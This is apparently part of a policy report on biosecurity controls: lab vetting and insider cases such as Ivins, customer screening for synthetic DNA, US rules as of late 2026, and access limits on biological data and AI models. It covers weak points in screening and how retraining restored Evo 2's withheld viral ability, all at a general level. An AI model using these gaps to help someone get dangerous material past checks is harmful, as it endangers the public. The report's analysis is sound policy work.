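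Suspension can also affect the government's own laboratories. In 2019 the CDC halted select agent work at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) in Maryland, partly because of problems decontaminating wastewater. The institute had regained full permission by the following spring. A suspension stops the work of researchers who did nothing wrong, as the closure of UK Biobank's platform did.

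The best-known criminal case began in January 2003, when Thomas Butler, who led the infectious diseases division at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. According to CDC, the FBI soon concluded that all the vials were accounted for and that the public was in no danger. Butler had signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but he later withdrew it.

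Prosecutors charged Butler with lying to investigators and with illegally transporting plague samples. In September they added 54 charges (Brickley, *Plague researcher charged with new crimes*). The jury acquitted him of lying about the vials and of most of the charges involving plague. It convicted him on 47 of 69 counts, but only three concerned plague, all for sending a package to Tanzania without the required licence and paperwork. The other 44 concerned money he received for clinical trials. He received a two-year prison sentence, and an appeals court upheld the convictions.

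Many scientists defended Butler throughout, arguing that the government had ruined a respected researcher who had voluntarily reported a problem and had not tried to hurt anyone. Prosecutors could reply that export rules apply to respected researchers too, and that the jury had found financial fraud. The verdict supports both points, but it also makes the case a poor example of catching a dangerous insider. The case may also have discouraged others from reporting missing samples. NIH reduces that risk for genomic data by being lenient towards researchers who report themselves.

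### Bruce Ivins and the insider problem

The anthrax letters led to the current vetting system and are also the hardest case for it. In 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed their investigation and concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone in sending the letters. Ivins was a microbiologist at USAMRIID who had spent much of his career working on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself in 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent.

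Part of the case was genetic. The spores in the letters belonged to a laboratory strain called Ames and included a few unusual variants. The FBI collected more than 1,000 Ames samples from laboratories and tested them for four of these variants. It found all four in only eight samples, and traced each one to a flask called RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and looked after. Investigators also relied on circumstantial evidence, including late nights he spent alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings. Other people had access to the flask, but the FBI said it had ruled them out.

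The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the science at the FBI's request. Its committee reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The same variants might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI hadn't explored thoroughly. The spores in the letters hadn't come straight from the flask, because someone had grown at least one further batch. The committee did not consider the rest of the investigation or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

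If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was an expert with a legitimate job, official permission and a good reason to have anthrax. The FBI's records check did not exist in 2001, so the letters aren't evidence that it failed. But Ivins had no criminal conviction, and he kept working at the institute for years after the checks began. Checking his credentials would have made him look safer, since few people were better qualified.

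A closer look at his history might have raised concerns. After his death, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records with a court's permission. It found a long history of serious psychological problems and concluded that information in the records should have disqualified him. But the panel already knew that the FBI considered him the killer. Without that hindsight, a history like his may stand out much less among thousands of employees.

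Simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose that one of the 8,902 people with approval will misuse a pathogen. Suppose also that a suitability assessment correctly identifies 95% of such people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would probably catch the dangerous person, but it would also flag about 445 harmless ones:

8,901 × 0.05 ≈ 445

Both percentages are assumptions, and real assessments are unlikely to be this accurate. An institution could watch flagged staff more closely instead of dismissing them. But if it removed everyone it flagged, it would lose hundreds of trained people for each person it flagged correctly, and employees might avoid psychiatric treatment for fear of losing their jobs.

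Ivins isn't the only reason to worry about insiders. At the 1999 hearing, Representative Bart Stupak said that the crimes involving these agents had been committed by laboratory staff targeting personal enemies, not by terrorists. A Justice Department official described a Texas hospital technician who made 19 people ill by contaminating doughnuts with *Shigella*, a common cause of dysentery. *Shigella* was not a select agent, so the technician would not have needed clearance to handle it.

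### Has vetting prevented attacks?

The programme says that since it began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no reported illnesses or deaths among the public. This is a good safety record, but it doesn't show how many attacks there would have been without vetting.

Biological attacks were already rare before the FBI began checking laboratory workers. Carus looked for every publicly known case of people using, acquiring or threatening to use biological agents during the twentieth century. He could substantiate only 27 terrorist cases worldwide, including threats and attempts to acquire an agent. Most of the confirmed cases with no identifiable culprit were anthrax hoaxes. He concluded that many would-be attackers lacked the technical ability to carry out their plans. If so, lack of skill was preventing attacks long before the checks began.

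Suppose that without vetting, someone would carry out an attack using a pathogen from an American laboratory once every 25 years on average. If attacks happen independently of one another, the chance of seeing none in the 23 years since 2003 is

e^(−23/25) ≈ 0.40

So even if vetting had no effect, there would be a 40% chance of a clean record. The record would be strong evidence that vetting works only if attacks would otherwise have been much more frequent, and nobody knows how frequent they would have been. At one attack every seven years, for example, the chance of a clean record without any effect from vetting would be about 4%.

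Vetting also does nothing about people who work outside regulated laboratories. Several of the cases in the 1999 hearing involved ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans. Thomas Leahy had a makeshift laboratory in his basement, and four members of a group called the Patriots Council planned to smear ricin on a US marshal's door handles. None of them needed a supplier's approval. The current law makes unregistered possession a crime in many such cases, so police can intervene without proving that someone planned an attack. This is an improvement on the situation in 1995, but it comes from the ban on possession rather than from vetting. A skilled person might also try to build a virus from synthetic DNA, which is why many DNA suppliers screen their customers separately.

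The case for vetting is stronger for outsiders like Harris, who had no legitimate access to plague bacteria and got them with a few false claims. Today he would face several independent obstacles. It is reasonable to believe they would stop or discourage some people, although counting attacks cannot confirm this.

### The cost to research

Stupak asked at the hearing whether laboratories would "just drop the work" if the rules became too burdensome. Some may have done so. The number of registered institutions has generally fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew between 2015 and 2024. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. That may be true, but an institution that found the rules too expensive could say the same. New applicants can also wait a long time. Two applications from 2019 were still pending at the start of 2024. The programme approved one that year, and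 the other applicant withdrew.

The most careful study of how the rules affected research found mixed effects. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010), by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, compared publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the rules changed. After 2002 there were more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions. But scientists also left the field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen among those studying a bacterium outside the rules. Each paper also cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding.

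Defenders of the programme argue that the rules aim to protect research. In his 2010 executive order on select agents, reproduced by CustomsMobile, President Obama called research on them essential to national security and told agencies to limit the harm that security measures do to legitimate work. Defenders can also point to the growth in papers as evidence that security and research are compatible, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The government greatly increased biodefence funding after the anthrax letters, and the field might have grown faster under lighter rules. Some of the money went into new high-security laboratories, which are expensive to build and take years to produce any papers, so vetting probably accounts for only part of the higher cost that critics cite.

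## Does customer screening for synthetic DNA work?

Researchers can order DNA online by uploading a sequence to a commercial supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), a US research consortium's report on workshops with suppliers, says that short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length pieces in about a week. Most customers are doing ordinary biology, but someone could also order DNA to build a virus, without having to deceive a microbe supplier as Larry Wayne Harris did.

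Suppliers use two checks to reduce this risk. Sequence screening compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Customer screening establishes who is buying and whether they have a legitimate reason. Suppliers need both because a match is not evidence of bad intent. Developers of vaccines and diagnostic tests regularly order parts of dangerous viruses.

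Software does much of the sequence screening, and its accuracy is fairly easy to measure. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a monthly test that NIST has run since August 2025. Suppliers label 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are known to be of concern and 200 are known not to be. The other 600 are ungraded. As of July 2026, the median supplier caught 96.75% of the sequences of concern, missing six or seven out of 200. Suppliers choose whether to take part, and those with poor screening have little reason to. The test doesn't cover customer screening, which is much harder to score.

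### What a supplier asks its customers

Under the US health department's guidance (HHS, 2023), suppliers should verify every customer's identity but need to verify legitimacy only when an order contains a sequence of concern. If the sequence check misses one, the supplier therefore has no particular reason to ask what the order is for. HHS also recommends verifying the legitimacy of anyone buying a benchtop synthesiser (a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory) that could produce sequences of concern.

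The identity check covers the contact person's name, institution, address and contact information, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025). A legitimacy check can go much further.

| What the supplier may ask for | What it helps to establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and contact details | The customer is a real person whom the supplier can reach | Who will use the DNA after delivery |
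| Affiliation | The customer works for an organisation that does this kind of research | Whether the organisation knows about the order |
| Stated use | The order makes sense for the project described | Whether the description is true |
| Biosafety approval | Someone else has reviewed the risks of the work | Whether the customer will keep to the approved work |
| References or publications | The customer has experience in the field | The customer's motive |

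The supplier has to consider both the individual and the institution, because an impostor can use a real university's name. Even a customer who passes every check could be an insider with bad intentions, as the FBI believed Bruce Ivins was. Small companies and independent researchers, on the other hand, may have good reasons for an order but no biosafety committee or publications to support it.

Much of the industry's practice comes from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which five large suppliers formed in 2009. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), members commit to a common protocol for screening sequences and customers, keeping records, and refusing and reporting orders. Battelle's *What are the Components of an Effective Biosecurity Customer Screening Protocol?* describes an older version that included a written statement of intended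 use, which is an intent attestation like NIH's research use statement. In *Biosecurity Screening*, an account of how it follows the protocol, the supplier Elegen says it verifies that every customer is "a legitimate researcher engaged in beneficial work". A supplier can check whether a customer is a legitimate researcher much more easily than whether the work is beneficial.

The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the British science and technology department (DSIT), sets baseline expectations for everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic DNA in the UK, including buyers. In the US, HHS also asks customers who pass sequences of concern to colleagues to consider whether the recipients have a legitimate use for them. Suppliers usually can't see these transfers, so they have to rely on customers to make them responsibly.

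### Who decides, and what happens when the answers are unclear

The supplier's staff decide whether to fill the order. Unlike a data access committee, they work for a business that earns money by filling orders and may lose a customer by asking too many questions. They look for warning signs such as evasiveness about identity, a stated use that doesn't fit the customer's business, or unusual demands for secrecy. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the US think tank IFP, reviews the warning signs in the government's earlier guidance.

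If something seems wrong, staff can ask the customer for more information or contact someone responsible for biosafety at the customer's institution. If they still have concerns, they can refuse the order and report it to the authorities. Battelle argues that a screening programme is "without teeth" unless the company acts on what it finds. But many cases lack clear evidence of wrongdoing. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that judgements about legitimacy are subjective, so two careful suppliers may reach different decisions about the same customer.

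NIST has some direct evidence of how much suppliers vary. In 2025 it placed an order that a supplier flagged, then submitted the same order to others. Suppliers processed three of twelve orders without any follow-up and the other nine after at least some. The three aren't necessarily failures. NIST explains that a supplier might not have screened the order, or might have judged the sequences safe or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer, but it doesn't say how many orders fell into each group. Because NIST was a legitimate customer, the exercise shows how inconsistent the process is but doesn't measure how often suppliers would turn away someone dangerous.

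A 2024 test by Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt was less reassuring, as nearly all the suppliers they approached filled their orders.

### The cost of checking a customer

Customer screening costs much more than sequence screening because people do most of it. In *AI to screen DNA orders*, Acelas cites a 2015 estimate that suppliers spend 87% of their screening time following up with customers. He also reports that a flagged order can take trained staff several hours, and that most suppliers do little to vet the customers who place such orders.

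Acelas and four colleagues later measured the cost of the routine parts of customer screening. According to *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a summary of their study, they paired each of 41 customer profiles with a simulated order for a sequence of concern and gave them to human screeners and five AI models. The tasks included checking affiliations, email domains and sanctions lists, and searching for relevant publications or patents.

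| | Human screeners | AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | About 80% | 90% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with specialised search tools |
| Average cost per customer | $14.04 | $1.18, including human review |

The team assumed that staff cost $54 an hour, so $14.04 pays for about 16 minutes. This is far less than the several hours that some suppliers report, probably because the study didn't include time spent waiting for a customer to reply or chasing a biosafety officer. With AI, gathering the information cost an average of $0.23, which leaves about $0.95, or roughly one minute of staff time, for a person to review the report. The team wants people to keep the final decision, but someone who spends a minute on each report will probably accept most of what it says.

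The effect on prices depends on how many orders a supplier flags. If each check cost $14.04, flagging 1% of orders would add an average of about 14 cents per order, and flagging 5% would add 70 cents. Both percentages are assumptions, and a single difficult case could cost much more than the average. Still, routine checks seem affordable if suppliers keep false alarms low.

The study used only 41 profiles, so the gap between 90% and 80% is a rough estimate. Acelas's team released a screening tool called Cliver alongside the study, so the team has an interest in showing that automation works. The AI models missed email problems more often with Chinese customers, largely because researchers in China are more likely to use personal addresses. Rejecting every personal address, as NIH tells its repositories to do, would fix the missed flags but turn away many honest scientists.

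Specialised tools helped models with most tasks but made them worse at finding a customer's earlier work. Models with access to academic databases searched the web less and missed patents and news articles. This matters for customers in industry, who may have a long record of legitimate work but few papers. Shared tools like Cliver could still make screening more consistent, since small suppliers wouldn't have to build their own, but if every supplier relies on the same tool, they will all make the same mistakes.

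### The weakest supplier

A refusal has little effect if the customer can buy the same DNA elsewhere. Suppose that a dangerous customer approaches n suppliers, and each refuses independently with probability p. The chance that at least one of them sells is

1 − pⁿ

If ten suppliers each refuse an order 90% of the time, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 65%. If they each refuse 99% of the time, the chance is about 10%. If one of the ten doesn't screen at all, it is 100%, however careful the others are. Real decisions aren't independent, because suppliers look at similar evidence and a convincing false identity might fool all of them. But the example still shows why average performance is a poor measure of protection.

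EBRC (2022) put the consortium's share of world synthesis capacity at about 80%. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, estimates that suppliers don't screen about 20% of orders. The consortium's share is an imperfect measure of good screening because suppliers have to demonstrate their capabilities when they join, but EBRC notes that they don't have to pass another test afterwards.

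Sharing information about refusals would help, because a second supplier could learn that the first had serious concerns. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* recommends a database that logs order information, along with procedures for communicating with law enforcement. But a shared record could spread mistakes. If one supplier rejects a researcher for using a personal email address, others might do the same without reviewing the case themselves. Researchers would need a way to see and challenge their records, and suppliers would have to protect confidential details of their customers' work.

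*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. This matters because some suppliers would still be weak even if the first two goals were met. But the uncertainty is hard to reconcile with publishing a list of approved suppliers, which honest customers need, because the list also draws attention to the companies missing from it.

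### Voluntary or mandatory rules

The case for voluntary screening is that it already covers most of the industry and is easy to change. Suppliers can adopt a better tool without waiting for new regulations, which is useful when AI can design sequences that look less like known pathogens. Mandatory rules could also favour large companies, which can afford to comply and have more influence over the rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists such regulatory capture among the main policy challenges. Customers would also face higher prices and slower deliveries under mandatory rules.

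Supporters of mandatory rules reply that a voluntary system favours companies that don't screen, since they have lower costs and can ship faster. ARI argues that uniform standards would protect against regulatory capture, and points to shared screening tools that let companies choose how much to spend. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025), also written for ARI, criticises letting suppliers certify themselves and calls for outside testing backed by a law.

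Major US suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole American market. They have relevant experience but also a commercial interest, because a law would make their competitors pay costs that these suppliers already pay. But support extends well beyond the industry. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports on a June letter to lawmakers whose supporters included biologists, national security experts and the heads of major AI companies.

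The weakest-supplier problem strengthens the case for mandatory rules, since the companies least likely to screen voluntarily are the ones that matter most. A national law can only partly solve this problem because suppliers can operate from other countries. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that foreign companies would comply to keep access to the American market, the world's largest. That is plausible for companies with many American customers, but a supplier that sells only in other countries would have no American sales to lose.

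### The law in December 2026

The US government's first guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary. In April 2024 the White House released a framework that would require researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gave 26 April 2025 as the expected start date for this requirement. Nine days after that date, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to revise or replace the framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the period that followed as uncertain.

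The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main requirements. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must verify their customers, send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA) through a NIST-verified screener, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers must block jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except during limited offline use.

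The biggest change is in enforcement. The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to certify themselves, whereas NIST will now set standards and test both screeners and suppliers. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could help officials notice someone who tries several companies. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Like UK Biobank's bans, these penalties give institutions a reason to supervise their staff.

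Most of this has not taken effect yet. The government is phasing in the policy over 340 days, and it takes full effect in October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the policy has replaced the 2024 framework but will replace the relevant parts of the 2023 HHS guidance only once it is fully in place. Until then, American suppliers screen customers largely under voluntary guidance, although they must obey existing export controls, sanctions and select agent rules.

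王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays specialists' reactions from the journal Science to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt said the rules would make misuse harder, and hoped they would push suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules don't cover the many benchtop DNA synthesizers already in use. They encourage manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the machines back, but don't require it. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, since screening synthetic DNA doesn't stop people from making pathogens in other ways.

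The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future president could change it. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would set broader requirements, but neither had become law by early December. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills and pass a single version early in the next Congress. The combined bill would cover every supplier selling to American or foreign customers, regardless of who funds the buyer. In California, Assembly Bill 1864 sought similar requirements at state level.

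The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), and Hopkins describes similar efforts in the UK and New Zealand. The UK's 2024 guidance doesn't itself legally require screening. DSIT commissioned RAND Europe to find out how many British suppliers and users have adopted screening since the guidance came out, and what stops the others.

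## How has biology restricted dangerous information and AI models?

Pathogen laboratories and DNA suppliers control physical materials. Biologists have also tried to restrict information, such as research papers, virus sequences and AI models. These restrictions are the closest precedent for AI safety artifacts, because they apply to digital files and are mainly meant to prevent misuse rather than protect patients' privacy.

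### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011, two NIH-funded research teams found genetic changes that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands submitted its paper to the journal Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted one to Nature. The findings could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, but they might also help someone make one.

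The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Official statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) show that the board was unanimous and considered its recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over the journals. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors would consider cutting the details only if there was a way to give them to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them.

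The plan therefore depended on controlled access, which the government had to design from scratch. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) lists some of the open questions, including who would store the details, decide which current and future researchers qualified, and penalise recipients who passed them on. The government's existing system for vetting people who handle select agents offered a possible model, but it didn't cover information.

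There were also legal obstacles. US export rules exempt research that scientists would ordinarily publish and share freely. Research can lose that exemption if the government requires a security review before publication, and scientists may then need a licence to share it with foreign colleagues, even those working in the US. A 2011 international agreement also linked access to flu virus samples with sharing the benefits of research on them. Some countries might have seen keeping results secret as a breach and stopped sending samples.

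In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers, including flu researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security. Some noted that the methods weren't new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group also saw no practical way to send the details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. It concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because the public health need was urgent, but that a system for sharing restricted details might be needed later.

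The NSABB reviewed revised versions of both papers in late March. Officials told the board that they still hadn't found a way to control access. The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. NSABB (2012) said that the revised papers didn't appear to enable immediate misuse, and that new evidence had strengthened the case for using the findings in disease surveillance. Board member Ken Berns gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*, saying that officials "couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency was willing to take it on.

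NIH director Francis Collins accepted the board's advice (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012), and the journals published the papers in May and June, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*. If Berns was right, the reversal reflected the lack of a working system for restricting access as much as the danger of the papers. The government had only a few months to build such a system, for finished papers that other scientists were waiting to read. Nature's editors later ruled out redacting key details or limiting them to selected readers in future. Science's editors supported an international system for sharing such details with people who need to know them.

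The US government then tried to identify risky work earlier. A March 2012 policy required agencies to review the research they funded and agree on precautions before the results were ready. The Congressional Research Service reports that NIH checked 785 projects involving the listed pathogens and toxins and found ten of concern, seven of them on influenza. Early review can't catch everything, because some dangerous findings are accidental. In 2001, researchers working on pest control unexpectedly made a mousepox virus that defeated vaccination in mice.

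In its November 2012 draft, the NSABB also proposed four signs that a flu finding might need restricted communication. The signs were that the research had produced a more harmful strain, that the danger was near-term, that countermeasures were inadequate, and that someone could misuse the information with little extra knowledge or skill. The board left the design of an access system to later discussions.

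### GISAID

GISAID, a database of virus sequences launched in 2008, has long had simple access requirements. According to Carter and Butchello, users register with an institutional email address and accept an access agreement. The agreement mainly protects the scientists who contribute data. Users must make "best efforts to collaborate" with them, as The Hindu explains, and can't freely pass the data on. The requirements do much less for security, because anyone at a university could probably meet them.

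The promise of credit seems to have encouraged sharing. By March 2021, GISAID held more than 700,000 genomes of the COVID-19 virus from over 160 countries, by far the largest collection in the world (Wadman, 2021, *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*). Some of the data came from countries that had been reluctant to use fully open databases, according to Wikipedia's article on GISAID's co-founder, *Peter Bogner (businessman)*. We can't tell how many of these countries would have shared openly without GISAID. GISAID has also claimed to be the first to make the virus's genome public, but the magazine Science found that much of the evidence contradicts this.

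A dozen scientists complained about how GISAID applied its rules, describing an opaque application process, unexplained interruptions to their access, and angry phone calls or threatening legal letters about resharing data (Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021)).

The best-known dispute began in March 2023, when Florence Débarre, a French evolutionary biologist, noticed sequences from the Huanan market in Wuhan that Chinese scientists had uploaded to GISAID. She and colleagues in several countries analysed them and reported evidence that the market had held mammals. GISAID suspended their accounts and told them by email that it was investigating complaints that they had broken the access agreement (GISAID, 2023). It also accused them of trying to publish before the Chinese team, whose own paper was under review.

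The researchers replied that they had tried to collaborate. In an email published in U.S. Right to Know's *Important Notice from GISAID* (2023), one of them said they had written on 11 March to the Chinese scientist who submitted the data and had not yet had a reply. According to Kopp and Corin, who write for the same advocacy group, GISAID said that no one in the group had answered its inquiries until it revoked their access. GISAID restored the accounts after about a day (Science Chronicle (2025)).

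The two sides' accounts could both be true, since the researchers could have contacted the Chinese team while ignoring GISAID. The dispute was hard to settle because "best efforts" has no clear meaning, and because GISAID both enforced the rule and decided whether someone had broken it. In a statement that April, GISAID said the agreement applies equally to all users and that a professional compliance team handles complaints promptly.

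Science published an investigation of GISAID the same month, reposted as Awesome Capital's *control issues* (2023). The investigation found that GISAID is run by an association registered in Munich that doesn't have to publish annual reports or accounts. Members of GISAID's two advisory groups said the groups rarely met. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, told the South China Morning Post (2023) that it is hard to trust an organisation that is "secretive and punitive". Bogner gave GISAID's side to The Telegraph in 2024, and the article presented the controls as a deliberate response to open databases that had failed to protect the laboratories producing the data.

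The disputes have continued. *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026) announces a reply by Nextstrain, which tracks how viruses evolve, and members of three other projects that used or produced COVID-19 data. Nextstrain accuses GISAID of rewriting history. When one organisation controls the main copy of a resource, as GISAID does, losing access can be a serious problem for researchers who have built their tools around it.

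### Biosecurity Data Levels

Newer proposals aim to stop AI models from learning dangerous biology. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes restricting new data according to what a model could learn from them. The proposal has five tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), and each tier adds controls to those of the tier before it.

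| Level | What the data could teach an AI model | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, though monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, access logs, limits on bulk downloads, a record of intent |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new hosts, survive outside them or evade detection | Accredited identity, hardware security keys, watermarks |
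| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people transmissible, severe or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, a secure research platform, decoy data |
| BDL-4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Pre-screening, facial recognition, monitoring across institutions |

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that scientists classify their data before collecting them, ideally with a simple official tool. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and a new Pathogen Data Board would handle the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues included the deadline and the right of appeal partly because of complaints about slow and seemingly arbitrary decisions by NIH's data access committees. They also want the rules to cover privately funded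 research, which many US biosafety policies leave out.

The proposal exempts data that already exist. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that nobody can recall high-risk data from the open web, so restricting the official copy would burden honest researchers without removing other copies. The exemption makes the system more practical but leaves AI developers free to use the data scientists have already published.

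Axios also reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more narrowly, as support for data controls in general, and say they designed the tiers to help put them into practice. They call the tiers hypotheses. The main assumption is that a model needs data closely related to a capability to acquire it. They expect laboratory measurements of what a virus does to be especially important, but acknowledge that several models predict from sequences alone how well viruses reproduce. If models can generalise this way, the tiers would need revision.

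Some of the controls are also unproven. Watermarks may not survive editing, systems that flag unusual behaviour lack good data on normal behaviour, and it may be impossible to keep sensitive data hidden over time while researchers work with them. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older US policies for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate", but their own tier definitions use the same phrase. They want the Pathogen Data Board to replace it with specific virus families, data types and quantities.

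### Managing access to the models

Carter and Butchello's framework, published in January 2026, focuses on the AI tools themselves. It combines a tool's risk with how people access it. A developer can release the full model, including its code, training data and weights, or keep the model on its own computers and let people use it through an API, which accepts requests and returns results.

| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use the API |
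|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | A general model of proteins or genomes with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

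Developers should choose a higher level if a tool uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. The framework refers them to a detailed rubric from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, but no agreed method exists for assigning a level. The developers interviewed for the framework had often made these decisions case by case, with little guidance.

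The checks that a user is identifiable and legitimate are light. The developer confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. To check that the user has a reason to use the tool, the developer might also examine their identity document or call them, and look for publications or other evidence that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would check funding documents or contact someone else at the institution. When an order is worrying, DNA suppliers often also ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks for AI tools because they produce a design, not the physical material.

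An API justifies lighter checks because the developer can watch for unusual requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, and users can't remove the safeguards. An API can also help researchers who lack the computers or expertise to run the model themselves. But monitoring for biological misuse is still underdeveloped, and some scientists may not want a company or government to see what they are working on.

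Several developers already use parts of this approach. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, through a website, while people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and has released a smaller version for academic research. Commercial interests also influence these decisions, so they aren't purely biosecurity controls. Microsoft and IBBIS restrict material from their study of DNA screening for a more direct security reason.

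Carter and Butchello's six case studies show that an organisation's size affects how easily it can control access. A small foundation shared datasets mainly with people it already knew, so it hadn't needed formal checks, but it still spent significant time and legal fees on a licence. A US national laboratory already had the computers, lawyers and vetting staff. Another national laboratory restricts its model of how epidemics spread to federal agencies. Its staff run the scenarios an agency asks for and present the results in briefings. This gives the laboratory a great deal of control, but few journals will publish work based on a model that other scientists can't inspect.

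### Does withholding data limit a model?

Developers have also left dangerous data out of training. Bloomfield and colleagues cite ESM3 as well as Evo 2, which did poorly on human viruses. EvolutionaryScale excluded viral proteins from the training data for the open version of ESM3, and this noticeably reduced its scores on tests involving viruses.

These results suggest that withholding data can limit what a model learns, but a user with the weights can restore some of the lost ability by retraining the model. Members of Bloomfield's team did this with Evo 2, and it got better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it hadn't seen. They compared the retrained model with the restricted version, so the result doesn't show that it matched a model trained on all the data from the start. Predicting sequences is also much easier than designing a working virus. Still, the experiment shows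 a weakness in openly releasing a restricted model while the missing data remain public.

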